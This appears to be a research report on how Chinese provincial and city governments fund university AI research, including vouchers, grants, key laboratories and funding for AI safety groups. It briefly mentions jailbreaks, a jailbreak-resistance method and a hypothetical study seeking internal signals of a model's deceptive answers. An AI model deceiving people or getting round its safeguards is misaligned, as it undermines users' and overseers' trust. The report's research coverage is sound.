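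- If the company leads, the university can still receive up to 5 million. The company could put in all 10 million of the partners' money, because the bureau sets a minimum contribution only for the leader and for the group as a whole.

A university laboratory may therefore do better to join a company's project than to lead one. To lead an application for 10 million yuan, though, the company usually needs 20 million yuan in revenue, research spending or cash.

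The bureau does not let a university use national, provincial or city budget money as its own contribution. If the bureau defines "self-raised funds" the same way for training vouchers, a laboratory could not pay its half of the rent from a national research grant.

A professor who already leads a city project, even a 300,000 yuan general project, can't lead a larger key-industry project until the bureau has accepted the first one for final review, which could take three years. Laboratory funding and subsidies that the city pays after the work is done don't count towards this limit, so a voucher probably doesn't either.

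Universities outside Shenzhen can join as partners and together receive up to 20% of a grant. A Zhejiang University laboratory, for example, could in theory receive 6 million yuan of a 30 million yuan award. The project leader must work full-time for the lead organisation, so a visiting professor couldn't run the project.

Shanghai's funding terms are easier for universities. In September 2025 its science commission (上海市科学技术委员会) invited proposals on 21 topics in information technology, with awards of up to 7 million yuan per project. It reserved 10 topics, mostly in industrial software and robotics, for companies. The other 11, worth up to 51 million of the 90 million yuan on offer, were open to universities. Companies that lead a project must contribute two yuan for every yuan they request, but universities do not have to.

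Most of the open topics were about robots or AI tools for science. The exception was a set of ten grants of 500,000 yuan each for researchers aged 35 or under, who could explore new approaches to problems such as the reliability and energy use of AI models. These grants run for one year, from December 2025 to November 2026. They provide more money per year than most foundation grants, but a doctoral student's work would take longer than a year.

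Hangzhou has a similar programme. The second batch of topics for its 2025 research plan includes a large model that builds and interprets 3D scenes, due within three years. Most of the other topics are medical or industrial, such as fire detection and drones.

### Key laboratories

A key laboratory is usually a research unit inside a university or institute. A government gives it official status and sometimes setup money. Shenzhen's science bureau pays up to 5 million yuan for a new one. Luo's *Shenzhen showers AI companies, workers with cash to boost local industry* reports the same maximum for newly approved AI laboratories under the city's December 2024 policy.

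Shanghai's awards for joint laboratories with foreign institutions are smaller. For 2025, the city's science commission (上海市科学技术委员会) offered up to 1.5 million yuan each to as many as five laboratories in any field. The money covers three years from December 2025, or up to about 500,000 yuan a year. Companies must match it, but universities don't have to.

Provincial key laboratory status can be worth more than the setup money. In Guangdong it brings extra application slots for foundation grants, most of them reserved for the laboratory's own researchers. A Zhejiang University project on generative AI hardware, one of the 48 major projects above, comes from a provincial key laboratory. An AI group without such a laboratory may benefit from joining one, even if it gets no money for equipment.

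### Computing clusters on campus

Many universities own clusters, but it is hard to show that a city or province paid for them. For example, Tongji University in Shanghai and the chip company Hygon built a cluster of 1,000 Chinese AI chips, due to open in May 2026 (叶, 2026, *全国高校首个GPGPU千卡集群即将落地*). 叶 describes it as the first of its size and type at a Chinese university, meant to serve research in all departments and help start new businesses, but does not mention any local government funding.

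Renting 1,000 A100s for a year at 6 yuan per card-hour would cost about 52.6 million yuan. Hygon's chips might well be cheaper, but a machine of this size still gives a university far more computing than it could rent with the help of a Shenzhen voucher. The voucher stops growing once a university spends 20 million yuan.

Local money may reach clusters in less visible ways. Hangzhou Dianzi University belongs to Zhejiang province, so provincial money in its ordinary budget could have helped pay for its supercomputing centre. Guangzhou's proposed upgrade of the supercomputer centre at Sun Yat-sen University could be another example. As of 5 December 2026, however, no document had been found that gives a local government's share of the cost of a university AI cluster in the five places.

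Universities can also use research grants to buy equipment. In Shenzhen, a university that uses a city grant to buy a scientific instrument costing 500,000 yuan or more must first show that the instrument wouldn't duplicate existing equipment, and must then share it through a city platform. If the city treats an AI server as a scientific instrument, a laboratory might have to let outsiders use it.

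### Institutes that cities back

City-backed institutes probably offer academics the most computing, but only to those affiliated with them. Beijing and the national science ministry backed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2018. Peng Cheng Laboratory opened in Shenzhen the same year, as a Guangdong provincial laboratory, and later became a national one. Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in 2020 with city support.

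Newer academies combine research with doctoral training. They include Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, the Shanghai Innovation Institute (上海创智学院) and the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute (深圳河套学院). No accounts found by 5 December 2026 show how much any of the six receives from its city, the central government and companies. The best guide to the scale is Shanghai's limit of 500 million yuan for one new-type research institute.

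There is better evidence of how money passes through an institute to universities. In April 2025, Shanghai's science commission (上海市科学技术委员会) and Shanghai AI Laboratory invited proposals for basic research on large models. They offered up to two grants of 500,000 yuan in each of nine technical areas. The best project in each area could receive another 1 million yuan, bringing the maximum total across all nine areas to 18 million yuan.

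Applicants submitted their proposals to the laboratory. Winners must agree with the laboratory on the expected results and tests or lose the grant, and their budgets must follow its rules. A professor who wins one of these grants therefore answers to both the laboratory and the city.

Universities won six of the first nine projects on the award list, with three going to Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two to Fudan University and one to East China Normal University. Two more went to a separate industrial technology institute that carries Shanghai Jiao Tong's name, and one to the Shanghai Innovation Institute. Work began in November 2025, four months later than planned.

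These grants provide money but don't automatically include access to the laboratory's computers. In March 2026 the laboratory launched a shared computing platform and announced cooperation projects on computing power and data, according to GMT8 Press' *Shanghai launches super-intelligent integration computing power platform and scientific intelligence database* (2026). To use the platform, a university group would need to ask whether it can join one of those projects.

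Academics usually get access to an institute's computing in one of two ways. Professors can take a joint post, keeping their university job while leading a team at the institute. Gao Wen, for example, was a Peking University professor when he became the founding director of Peng Cheng Laboratory. Doctoral students can join through joint training, in which the university enrols them and awards the degree, while the institute provides a second supervisor, a project and an account on its machines.

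Both arrangements have drawbacks for the university laboratory. Access is normally tied to a person or project, so colleagues with no link to the institute don't get it. The institute may also have a say in the research topic and in what the team publishes. A professor who moves to an institute full-time could no longer lead a Shenzhen general project for the university, because the bureau requires project leaders, except doctoral students, to work full-time for the applicant.

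An institute also has its own priorities, and one that has to earn its own income may have less computing to spare for academics. Shenzhen's science bureau (深圳市科技创新局) counts Peng Cheng's newest supercomputer, Cloud Brain III, among the city's major research facilities. The policy studies the bureau wants to fund in 2026 include one on how the city could use the machine for AI in medicine, materials and other sciences, and another on how new-type research institutes can balance basic research for the public good with the need to operate commercially.

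### Salaries, students and machines

Under the usual rules for Chinese research grants, a project can pay postgraduates, postdoctoral researchers and people hired for the work. It can't normally pay permanent professors' regular salaries, though universities can use overheads for bonuses. Each fund has its own list of forbidden expenses, so it's worth checking the details with the laboratory's finance office.

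Beijing and Shenzhen fund general projects with a lump sum, so a research group doesn't need approval for each type of spending. It could start by renting chips and later use the remaining money to pay a student, which it can't do with a voucher.

Shenzhen limits overheads to 30% of a project's direct costs, excluding equipment. If a project buys no equipment, up to about 69,000 yuan of a 300,000 yuan grant could go to overheads, leaving about 231,000 for research. For purely theoretical research, such as mathematics, the limit is 60%.

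Key laboratory funding is better suited to equipment and shared facilities. Institutes can employ researchers and buy computers directly, which may explain why cities favour them for large AI projects. For an ordinary university group, a foundation grant is the simplest way to pay a student, but a voucher or an institute's cluster is more useful for a large experiment.

### How the sums compare with vouchers

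The table shows how much computing each award could rent at 6 yuan per card-hour if the group spent all of it on A100s.

| Source | Maximum or standard award | Length | Does a university have to add money? | A100 card-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guangdong general project | 100,000 yuan | 3 years | Not stated | About 17,000 |
| Beijing general project | 200,000 yuan | 3 years | Not stated | About 33,000 |
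| Shanghai general project | 200,000 yuan on average | From May 2025 | Not stated | About 33,000 |
| Shenzhen general project | 300,000 yuan | Up to 3 years | No | 50,000 |
| Shanghai large-model grant | 500,000 yuan, then 1 million for the best | 1 year for the first stage | Not stated | About 83,000, then 167,000 |
| Shanghai information technology programme | 500,000 to 7 million yuan | 1 to 2 years | No | About 83,000 to 1.2 million |
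| Shenzhen key-industry programme | 30 million yuan, shared among partners | Set by contract | Yes, if it leads | 5 million |
| Shenzhen training voucher | 10 million yuan a year per university | Yearly | Yes, half the rent | About 3.3 million, including the university's half |

Shenzhen's 1,500 general projects could cost up to 450 million yuan, nearly as much as the 500 million the city set aside for training vouchers. But these projects cover every science, so only part of the money goes to AI. Luo reported that the city also promised 300 million yuan a year for AI research, with up to 10 million for a basic research project or 30 million for a major breakthrough. Universities have to compete with companies for some of that money.

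Shenzhen's Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau (深圳市科技创新局) also wants a study of how to direct 30% of the city's research fund to basic research in general. At 30% of the fund's 2026 budget of 9.1 billion yuan, that would be about 2.7 billion yuan, more than five times the voucher pool.

Shanghai provided 231 million yuan for foundation projects in 2025, well under half of the 600 million it promised for compute vouchers, though that money may have to last several years. An institute that received 500 million yuan over five years would get 100 million a year, or 43% of the foundation's 2025 awards across all fields. The city plans to give companies even more, adding 1 billion yuan a year for AI businesses until 2030, according to City News Service's *Shanghai Boosts AI Corporate Development With Additional Funds* (2026).

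A grant and a voucher could in principle pay for the same experiment. For the Shenzhen group that rents 16 A100s for 840,960 yuan, a general project grant of 300,000 yuan and a voucher for 420,480 yuan would together cover 86% of the rent. The grant is below the limit on other public money for a project's computing. But if the bureau doesn't accept grant money as "self-raised", the group would have to spend the grant on its students and find the half of the rent that the voucher doesn't cover elsewhere.

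## How much reaches academic AI safety groups?

Searches up to 5 December 2026 found no figure for how much provincial and city money reaches academic AI safety groups, and the evidence is too thin for a reliable estimate. At least some does reach them. A recent alignment paper acknowledges a Beijing talent programme, and Zhejiang put a safety alignment project at Zhejiang University on its list of proposed major projects for 2025. Neither source gives the size of the award.

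### Funders named in safety papers

Researchers usually name their funders at the end of a paper, and these acknowledgments may be the easiest public evidence of small grants to find. The clearest example of local support is *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies how fine-tuning affects a model's alignment. It cites earlier research that found fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the user doesn't intend it. The paper acknowledges support from the Beijing Nova Program, which the city's science commission runs for promising young scientists, and from five National Natural Science Foundation of China projects.

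The acknowledgement doesn't show how much the city paid or what the money was for. It could have supported a student or paid for chip rental. The grant might not have funded these experiments, since researchers often list every grant they hold. One grant can also appear in several papers, so anyone measuring local support should count distinct grant numbers as well as papers.

*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) lists more funders, many of them at Renmin University of China in Beijing. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to align a model. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to score answers as those people would, and developers train the first model to earn high scores.

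| Type of support | *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* | *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* |
|---|---|---|
| National | Five National Natural Science Foundation projects | One foundation grant, one grant from the national key research programme, and an education ministry research centre |
| City | Beijing Nova Program | Possibly, through a Beijing key laboratory |
| Company | None named | An Alimama fund and a joint programme with Huawei |
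| University | None named | Renmin's development fund, several research platforms and its computing cloud |

The key laboratory is hard to classify, because the money it passes on could come from the city, the university or national grants. Counting every "Beijing key laboratory" as a city funder could therefore overstate the city's role.

Renmin's cloud is a reminder that a safety group may not need a voucher, which a Beijing university generally can't claim anyway.

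Two papers are too few to show how often safety researchers receive local money, especially as both have links to Beijing. Searches up to 5 December found no count of how often such money goes to the safety groups at Peking, Tsinghua, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Zhejiang or Sun Yat-sen universities, or at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen.

Even a good count could miss vouchers. Shenzhen pays the data centre, so researchers who use a voucher might acknowledge the data centre instead of the city, or not acknowledge any support.

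### Safety topics in project guides

Project guides show what local governments want to fund next, beyond the past funding recorded in acknowledgements. Hunan province's 2026 guide for key research projects, *2026年度湖南省重点研发计划项目申报指南*, includes large-model safety in only one of its 17 AI items. That item lists 大模型内生安全 ("built-in safety of large models") alongside new network designs, reasoning, machine learning, multi-agent systems and AI tools for science.

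The province does not define "built-in safety" (内生安全). It could cover training a model to resist hostile prompts, studying its internal workings or protecting the software around it. The guide also uses the term for communication networks, where it refers to security designed into the system. A university could probably fit an alignment project under this heading, but reviewers might expect something closer to cybersecurity.

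Hunan is much more specific about content security. Another item asks for a system that puts hidden watermarks in audio and video and detects tampering:

- More than 96.5% of the watermark must survive compression or cutting.
- The system must identify at least 97.5% of faked content correctly.
- It must be in commercial use in at least two industries, with at least 100 users.
- The team must publish at least one invention patent application and register two software copyrights.

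A company must lead this project, although the province encourages it to work with universities. A university safety group could therefore join only as a partner, and would be helping to build a product.

Searching the guides for technical terms can be misleading. For example, Hunan asks mineral prospecting researchers to use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that alignment researchers also study, to build a model that finds gold and antimony. A keyword search would count this project as alignment research and would miss a safety project with a more general title.

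Zhejiang's major project is the closest match found in the five places because it is specifically about the safety alignment of large models. Shanghai's ten grants for young researchers match less closely because they also cover topics such as energy use. If all ten went to work on the reliability of AI models, they would total 5 million yuan, about 5.6% of the 90 million yuan in the city's 2025 information technology call.

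A fuller search of guides from the five places might find more safety topics. It would still miss some of the money, because researchers choose their own questions for the local science foundations' general projects. An interpretability group can apply for one even if officials haven't asked for interpretability research. The titles on the foundations' award lists would be more useful than the guides for finding such projects.

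### Beijing's safety laboratory and institute

The Beijing Key Laboratory of Artificial Intelligence Safety and Superalignment is dedicated to "superalignment", the problem of keeping AI systems under control when they are more capable than people. The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads the laboratory, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as co-founders. According to its *Laboratory Profile*, it has more than 50 researchers in fields that include AI, psychology, brain science and ethics.

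The laboratory plans to combine two approaches to alignment. In one, people or other systems check and correct a model from outside. The other works on the model's internal mechanisms, so that it behaves safely without relying entirely on those checks. The laboratory also wants to test its methods on frontier models, the most advanced available. Its aims are therefore much closer to AI safety than to content security.

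The value of city status to the two universities is less clear. No budget for the laboratory had been found by 5 December, and the profile does not mention a shared computer. For scale, Shenzhen pays at most 5 million yuan to set up a key laboratory, which would be about 100,000 yuan each for 50 researchers, though Beijing's terms may be quite different. The academy is also a national body, so national money probably pays for some of the team.

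In March 2025 the laboratory joined a city "innovation matrix" for AI safety and governance with six other Beijing key laboratories, one of which works on AI safety and standards. The matrix could help university groups find partners, but the profile shows no sign that it gives them grants.

A related organisation, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), monitors risks, tests models and develops safeguards. It is also working with partners on a system for evaluating AI ethics and safety, and on foundation models meant to be safe from the start. Its research includes Jailbreak Antidote, a method meant to help a model resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safeguards) by adjusting its internal activity as it runs.

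The institute and the key laboratory have the same founding head, Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation, according to the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) profile *Yi ZENG* (2025). Other researchers may also hold more than one post, so adding up each organisation's staff or grants could count the same people and money twice.

### Safety research in Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the most important city-backed institute for safety research. It co-authored about one in ten of the frontier safety papers in a national survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Co-authorship suggests that outside researchers can benefit from the laboratory's staff or equipment, but it doesn't show which university groups get computing time or how much they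 get.

The laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 for managing the risks of frontier models, including misuse and loss of control. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs a national group on AI safety standards. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he urged members to anticipate frontier risks and explore whether countries could recognise each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

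The standards work is broader than the laboratory's research on frontier risks. One vice-chair comes from a police ministry research institute, and two others from the national computer emergency response centre and an information security testing centre. The national cybersecurity standards committee's published priorities for 2026 include agent safety and guardrails, along with personal data protection and services in which AI imitates a person. University groups could find work on any of these, but only some of it would concern alignment.

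Peking University also has an "LLM Safety Alignment Center" at its innovation centre in Pudong, Shanghai. The centre builds on research by Yang Yaodong's team, according to Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center*. The team's work includes:

- BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers in which people labelled helpfulness and harmlessness separately.
- Safe RLHF, a training method that rewards helpful answers while limiting harmful ones.
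- Aligner, a small model that corrects the answers of a larger one.

This is alignment research, but the university presents the centre largely as a service to business, especially small and medium-sized companies. The university does not name the centre's funders. If the centre is registered as a separate legal entity in Shanghai, it might qualify for city schemes that the university's Beijing laboratories could not use. Any grant would then go to a Shanghai organisation, and a count of grants by university might miss it.

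### Content security, robustness or alignment?

The table sorts the work by its main aim. Some entries could fit under more than one heading, and official topic names are often too short to show which fits best.

| Work | Main aim | Local money |
|---|---|---|
| Hunan's watermarking project | Content security | Sum not found |
| Hunan's "built-in safety" topic | Unclear, probably robustness | Sum not found |
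| Shanghai's grants for young researchers | Partly robustness | 500,000 yuan each |
| Shanghai's support for AI 安全 governance platforms | Unclear | Up to half the cost, with a limit of 20 million yuan |
| Beijing-AISI | Testing, ethics and robustness | Not found |
| Zhejiang University's major project | Alignment | Sum not found |
| *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* | Alignment | Beijing Nova Program, sum not given |
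| Peking University's centre in Shanghai | Alignment | Not found |
| Beijing Key Laboratory of Artificial Intelligence Safety and Superalignment | Alignment and loss of control | Not found |

Alignment has the most entries but may not get the most money. A search for safety research easily finds organisations with "alignment" in their names, but misses many content filters and deepfake detectors, which local governments may fund under media, policing or cybersecurity. None of the projects is mainly about privacy, probably for the same reason.

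Progress in one area of 安全 may not carry over to another. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating, according to a summary in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. A city could therefore spend heavily on 安全 and do little for researchers who work on loss of control.

Official interest in that problem may be growing. The newsletter reported in September that China's AI regulator had warned of loss of control and of biological risks from AI. If provinces and cities follow, their 2027 guides may give university groups more specific topics than Hunan's short phrase does.

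### What surveys show about funding

Concordia AI's July 2026 survey counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety from China in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. It also identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Universities are therefore the main place to look for safety researchers who could apply for local grants.

The survey measures papers rather than funding. A group can publish more because it has won a grant, recruited students or borrowed a company's computers. Monthly counts can also vary with conference deadlines, so two months of data are not enough to establish a steady trend.

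EconoTimes found no figures that isolate funding for independent safety researchers. It quotes Nick Corvino, who wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026 that these researchers have "basically no money". He blames limited philanthropy and a shortage of established full-time jobs. He was writing about people outside large institutions, so his claim isn't evidence that university groups are equally short of funds.

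Local schemes do little to fill this gap because they generally pay organisations. Corvino also argues that the rules on charities and foreign funding favour work inside established institutions.

Little is known about how much of China's charitable giving goes to AI safety. Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and the research organisation Yishan Data estimated that charities and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan of this, but the estimate does not separate AI safety from other research.

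To give a grant to a Chinese safety group, a foreign foundation or other non-profit must either register an office in China or carry out a temporary project through a Chinese partner. Money for a temporary project has to pass through the partner's bank account and be accounted for separately.

Grants from domestic charities could also bring in some local money, because a Shanghai scheme tops up charitable grants for basic research. As of 5 December, no example of a safety group using the scheme had been found.

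National policy gives researchers more reason to expect support, but it doesn't specify an amount. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that China had begun to discuss catastrophic risks from frontier AI more concretely. The association's Chinese name means "research network", so it may help existing groups work together but have little money to give them.

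### Is an estimate possible?

The number of groups is the best starting point for an estimate, but the result depends almost entirely on the amount assumed for each group. If each of the 20 university groups in Concordia AI's survey held one general project of the size Shenzhen funds, worth 300,000 yuan over three years, together they would receive 2 million yuan a year. If each instead held a two-year grant of 7 million yuan, the maximum in Shanghai's information technology call, the total would be 70 million yuan a year.

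The second total is 35 times the first, and the actual amount could be below the first or above the second. Some groups may receive nothing from their province or city, while others may hold several grants or use an institute's computers. Some of the 20 groups may also be outside the five places.

The most useful missing figures are the budget of Beijing's superalignment laboratory, the size of Zhejiang's alignment award and the value of the Nova grant. The last may be the easiest to trace, because the paper gives the grant number, which someone could look up if the city publishes a list of awards.

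## How do local industrial goals shape what gets funded?

Local governments steer AI money towards their own industries through the conditions they attach to it. They list the fields they favour, reward developers who register models, prefer Chinese chips and keep much of the spending local. They also ask for results that a company could sell. AI safety research can meet these conditions when a product needs it, but researchers whose study has no product usually have to seek funding from a science foundation.

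### Lists of favoured topics

Beijing's industry bureau (北京市经信局) reserves the best terms in its 2026 voucher round for institutes working on world models, embodied AI, AI for science and agents. A world model predicts how an environment will change, and embodied AI controls a robot or another machine. The bureau ends the list with 等 ("and so on"), so an institute could propose another topic but would have to persuade the bureau that the topic qualifies.

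Shanghai's industry commission focuses its 2026 vouchers on industries as well as technologies. Its list covers smart devices, online services, autonomous driving, embodied AI, AI for science and one-person companies. It also covers business services, finance, education, healthcare, tourism, city management, advertising and transport. Most applied projects could fit at least one of these categories, but the list doesn't include AI safety.

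Shenzhen's training voucher has no topic list, but the city's industrial research programme does. In *2026年度深圳市重点产业研发计划*, its list of research directions, Shenzhen's science bureau divides AI into seven areas, three of which are robot parts, robot hands and the control of robot bodies. The bureau also asks for several kinds of safety research:

- Interpretability, privacy, and the 安全 ("safety" or "security") and evaluation of models.
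- Protection of agents against new cyberattacks.
- Safe interaction between robots and people, and ways to test it.

This is much more specific than Hunan's phrase "built-in safety".

Some basic research funding also depends on local industrial goals. Shenzhen's science bureau planned to fund up to 63 key projects, at up to 3 million yuan each, in the first 2026 batch of its natural science fund. It tied them to the "20+8" plan, the city's list of emerging and future industries. Researchers could choose some of the topics themselves, but the bureau asked them to consider Shenzhen's industrial needs.

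### Registered models and minimum sizes

Beijing refunds part of the computing cost of newly registered models and agents. Shenzhen's industry bureau lets companies use its model voucher only for generative models that the national internet regulator has on file. Both rules favour public-facing products. They also favour content security, as Yizhuang's model voucher does. A laboratory that trains a model only to study how it fails has no reason to register it.

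Minimum project sizes favour projects that already have money or customers. Beijing requires 20 million yuan in computing contracts for its large-project tier. Shenzhen's industry bureau pays 30% of the cost of "benchmark" AI applications that cost at least 10 million yuan.

The Shenzhen bureau has loosened some of its rules to help smaller companies. In 2026 it halved the minimum spend for redeeming a model voucher, to 500,000 yuan. It also stopped requiring developers of new AI products to have at least five contracts or 100,000 individual users to qualify for the smaller of its two application grants.

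### Chinese chips

The city of Beijing wanted its AI computing infrastructure to be self-sufficient by 2027. In a 2024 draft, it offered to subsidise companies that bought Chinese graphics chips, according to South China Morning Post's *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips*. Its 2026 voucher doesn't pay a higher rate for Chinese chips, but the industry bureau won't cover equipment that national authorities have called a security hazard or advised against using. The bureau doesn't list this equipment, so anyone planning to rent Nvidia chips should check whether they are covered before signing.

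Beijing also funds software that makes Chinese chips easier to use. In September 2026 the city's science commission (北京市科委) proposed projects on FlagOS, an open-source software stack for running AI models on different makers' chips. Companies lead all of the first 14 projects listed in its *2026年度“中央引导地方”及“新一代信息通信技术创新”专项众智FlagOS加速计划方向拟立项课题公示清单*. Five of those projects use FlagOS-Robo, the version for robots.

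Shanghai's voucher forms are more neutral between foreign and domestic chips. The city's industry commission lists Nvidia's A100, A800 and H100 alongside Huawei's Ascend 910B as examples. Hangzhou and Wenzhou accept foreign chips but pay a lower rate for them.

Shenzhen's industry bureau supports centres that move companies' models onto Chinese chips and software. It covers up to 30% of what each customer pays, with a limit of 1.5 million yuan per customer. Only companies count as customers, so a university group moving its interpretability tools from Nvidia to Ascend chips would get no help from this scheme.

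### Keeping the money local

Shenzhen's training vouchers can be used only at data centres that operate in the city. In the industrial research programme, at least half of a project's team must work full-time for the applicants and have paid Shenzhen social insurance for the previous three months. The science bureau lets companies from other cities take part but gives them none of the grant.

The city's industry bureau also pays robot makers 5% of their sales, up to 3 million yuan, if they design or build the robots in Shenzhen. To qualify, a company needs at least 20 million yuan in sales of the product in the previous year.

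Local industrial goals favor products over research findings. A robot factory pays wages and taxes in one city, while a published method for finding hidden flaws in AI models helps developers everywhere. A city has less reason to fund research when most of the benefit goes elsewhere, which is a common argument for funding such work nationally.

### Reports and targets

In Shanghai, applicants have to report what their training achieved. The commission's examples include a picture generator that draws hands more accurately and makes more attractive images. An interpretability group could report a scientific finding, but the form includes no guidance on how officials would judge it.

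Shenzhen's industrial research programme requires each project's academic, technical and economic targets to be at least as high as those in the city's topic guide. The science bureau uses the project's targets to choose what to fund and to decide whether a finished project has succeeded, and it doesn't normally allow changes to them. A project with a negative result could therefore count as a failure, even if the result is scientifically valuable.

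Longgang district in Shenzhen judges robot projects partly on their commercial prospects. In *2026年深圳市龙岗区场景应用揭榜项目扶持申报指南*, the district offers 100,000 to 3 million yuan to organisations that supply robots for a particular use. Reviewers score the projects on technical innovation, new business models, marketing, results in use, value as an example to others and potential for growth. The district pays 40% in advance and the rest when the project passes its final review.

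### Why officials favour products

Economists often explain China's local industrial policy by the way the Communist Party promotes officials. In a 2005 paper, Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou studied provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and found that those with faster-growing economies were more likely to be promoted. But in 2012, Victor Shih and colleagues found no sign that growth helped officials rise within the party's Central Committee. Connections, education and the tax revenue their provinces collected mattered more.

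Growth and tax revenue both give leaders a reason to support local companies. But these studies cover leaders far more senior than voucher office staff, so they can't explain individual awards.

Shenzhen wants the value added by its AI industry to grow by at least 10% in 2026, according to *新质生产力领航深圳“20+8”产业政策3.0版将出炉* (齐, 2026). Under its action plan for 2025 and 2026, the city aimed to have more than 3,000 AI companies and more than 10 unicorns, private companies worth over $1 billion (集微网, 2025). It also wants more trustworthy and reliable models, but the plan's main numerical targets are for companies and business incubators.

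The city's industry bureau also has to justify its budget. It hires outside evaluators to review its AI programme and uses their findings to decide later funding. It checks the revenue that applicants report against the figures they gave the city's statistics office. Evaluators can count sales easily but would struggle to count the harm that a safety test prevented. When the bureau revised its rules in April 2026, it said that AI support should promote self-reliance and emphasise applications.

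Officials also hear from companies directly. At Shenzhen's annual political meetings in February 2026, Chen Ning, chairman of AI chip company Intellifusion and a member of the city's advisory body, urged the government to set up a task force on chips for running models. Another member, Hu Jinmin, called for regular public discussions about AI governance and for test zones to help bring products to market sooner (齐 covered both proposals).

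### Three test proposals

To illustrate how these rules work together, the table shows how well three hypothetical university projects would fit the main schemes. One builds a content filter, one tests the safety of robots, and one studies a model's internal workings without making a product.

| Scheme | Content filter | Robot safety test | Interpretability study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing main voucher | Only through an eligible company or institute | Favoured topic, but universities can't apply | Not a named topic, and universities can't apply |
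| Shanghai voucher | Good fit if a favoured industry uses it; universities unclear | Favoured field; universities unclear | Weak fit; universities unclear |
| Shenzhen training voucher | Fine-tuning qualifies | Only if the group trains a large model | Mostly ineligible |
| Shenzhen industrial research programme | Probably fits | Named topic | Named topic, but needs a company and economic targets |
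| Local general projects | Possible with a basic research question | Possible with a basic research question | Good fit |
| National plan for explainable AI | Poor fit | Poor fit | Good fit |

The group fine-tunes a model to filter out banned or harmful text before a chatbot displays it. An advertising company plans to use the filter, and Shanghai lists advertising among its favoured industries. In Shenzhen, the fine-tuning qualifies for a voucher, but the filter probably needs too little computing to reach the minimum spend unless the group combines its contract with those of other laboratories.

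In Beijing, the advertising company could try to claim a voucher for its chatbot if it registered the chatbot's model after 1 January 2026. A filter by itself might not count as a new model product. The project could also suit Shenzhen's research programme, since it has a customer and its applicants could promise sales.

The group's robot safety test checks whether a humanoid robot stops when a child runs in front of it and whether it refuses a spoken order to do something dangerous. This test is the best match for Shenzhen's research programme because the science bureau asks for exactly this kind of test.

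If the university led the project, it would need a Shenzhen company as a partner and would have to contribute its own money. The bureau waives that contribution for university-led projects on sustainable development, but not for university-led AI projects. A robot maker would be the obvious partner, but it might not want the group to publish its robot's failures. The partners should agree on what the group can publish before they apply.

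Shenzhen's industry bureau also supports shared technical platforms, including centres that evaluate AI, and public institutions can apply to build them. A training voucher would be less useful to the group because it doesn't cover running an existing robot model, but the group might qualify if it trained a large model to search for situations in which the robot fails.

Robot makers would have more reason to pay for such tests if national standards required them. In March 2026, with help from Northeastern University in Shenyang and others, the national cybersecurity standards committee published *工业具身智能安全标准化研究*, a study of possible standards for industrial robots that use embodied AI. A cybersecurity standard might not cover dangerous orders, however, since a robot can obey one without being hacked.

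**Interpretability study.** The group looks for signals inside a downloaded model that could warn of a deceptive answer, and plans to publish a paper and its code. Shenzhen's science bureau lists interpretability in its industrial programme, but the group would still need a partner company and economic targets. It might find a medical software company that wants to explain its model's diagnoses, but the project would then be about diagnosis instead of deception.

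An institute in Beijing could argue that the study would make agents more reliable and so belongs in the top voucher tier. It would still need a registered model.

Shenzhen's industry bureau also rewards open-source AI software with up to 1 million yuan. The group's code might qualify if many people used it, but the bureau gives priority to software that replaces foreign technology. The reward comes too late to pay for the original research.

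Science foundations suit this project better. Beijing's general and "non-consensus" grants don't require a product. However, the city foundation also has larger "AI+" grants, whose topics include interpretability as an aid to mathematics. In *2026年度北京市自然科学基金交叉融合重点项目指南*, the foundation asks for interpretable models that help solve partial differential equations, which describe things such as heat and fluid flow.

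The closest match is a national programme from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which aims to address deep learning's poor robustness and interpretability (*可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南*). Its main questions are why deep learning works, how to combine learning with explicit rules, and how to use the new methods in science. Researchers studying deception would have to present their work as addressing one of these questions. For key projects, the foundation also prefers applicants with links to industry and practical use, so industrial goals affect this funding too.

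### Shenzhen and Shanghai

Shenzhen is a centre of electronics manufacturing, while Shanghai is China's main financial centre. If local industry shapes funding, the two cities should favour different projects.

Shenzhen's "Robot Valley" has more than 200 companies that make robots or their parts. In 2025 the city and its districts raised 4.5 billion yuan, mainly for AI models, robot parts and complete robots, according to 环球网. A company founder there said he could find designers, sensor makers and independent testing organisations within 10 kilometres. His company and the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology won a place in a national robot research programme. A university group with a robot safety test would therefore have plenty of potential partners nearby.

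In Shanghai, the content filter may be easier to match with an industry on the voucher list. Banks, schools, advertisers and tourism companies all belong to listed industries, and any of them might want to control what a chatbot tells customers. An interpretability group could also look for a bank that needs to explain its model's lending decisions.

The two cities' priorities overlap, though. Shanghai also favours embodied AI, and Shenzhen lists model evaluation, which could cover a filter. Shanghai's 2025 measures also support 安全 (safety or security) governance platforms. The industries in each city may therefore affect which companies a university can work with more than which topics it can study.

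### Do industrial goals crowd out safety?

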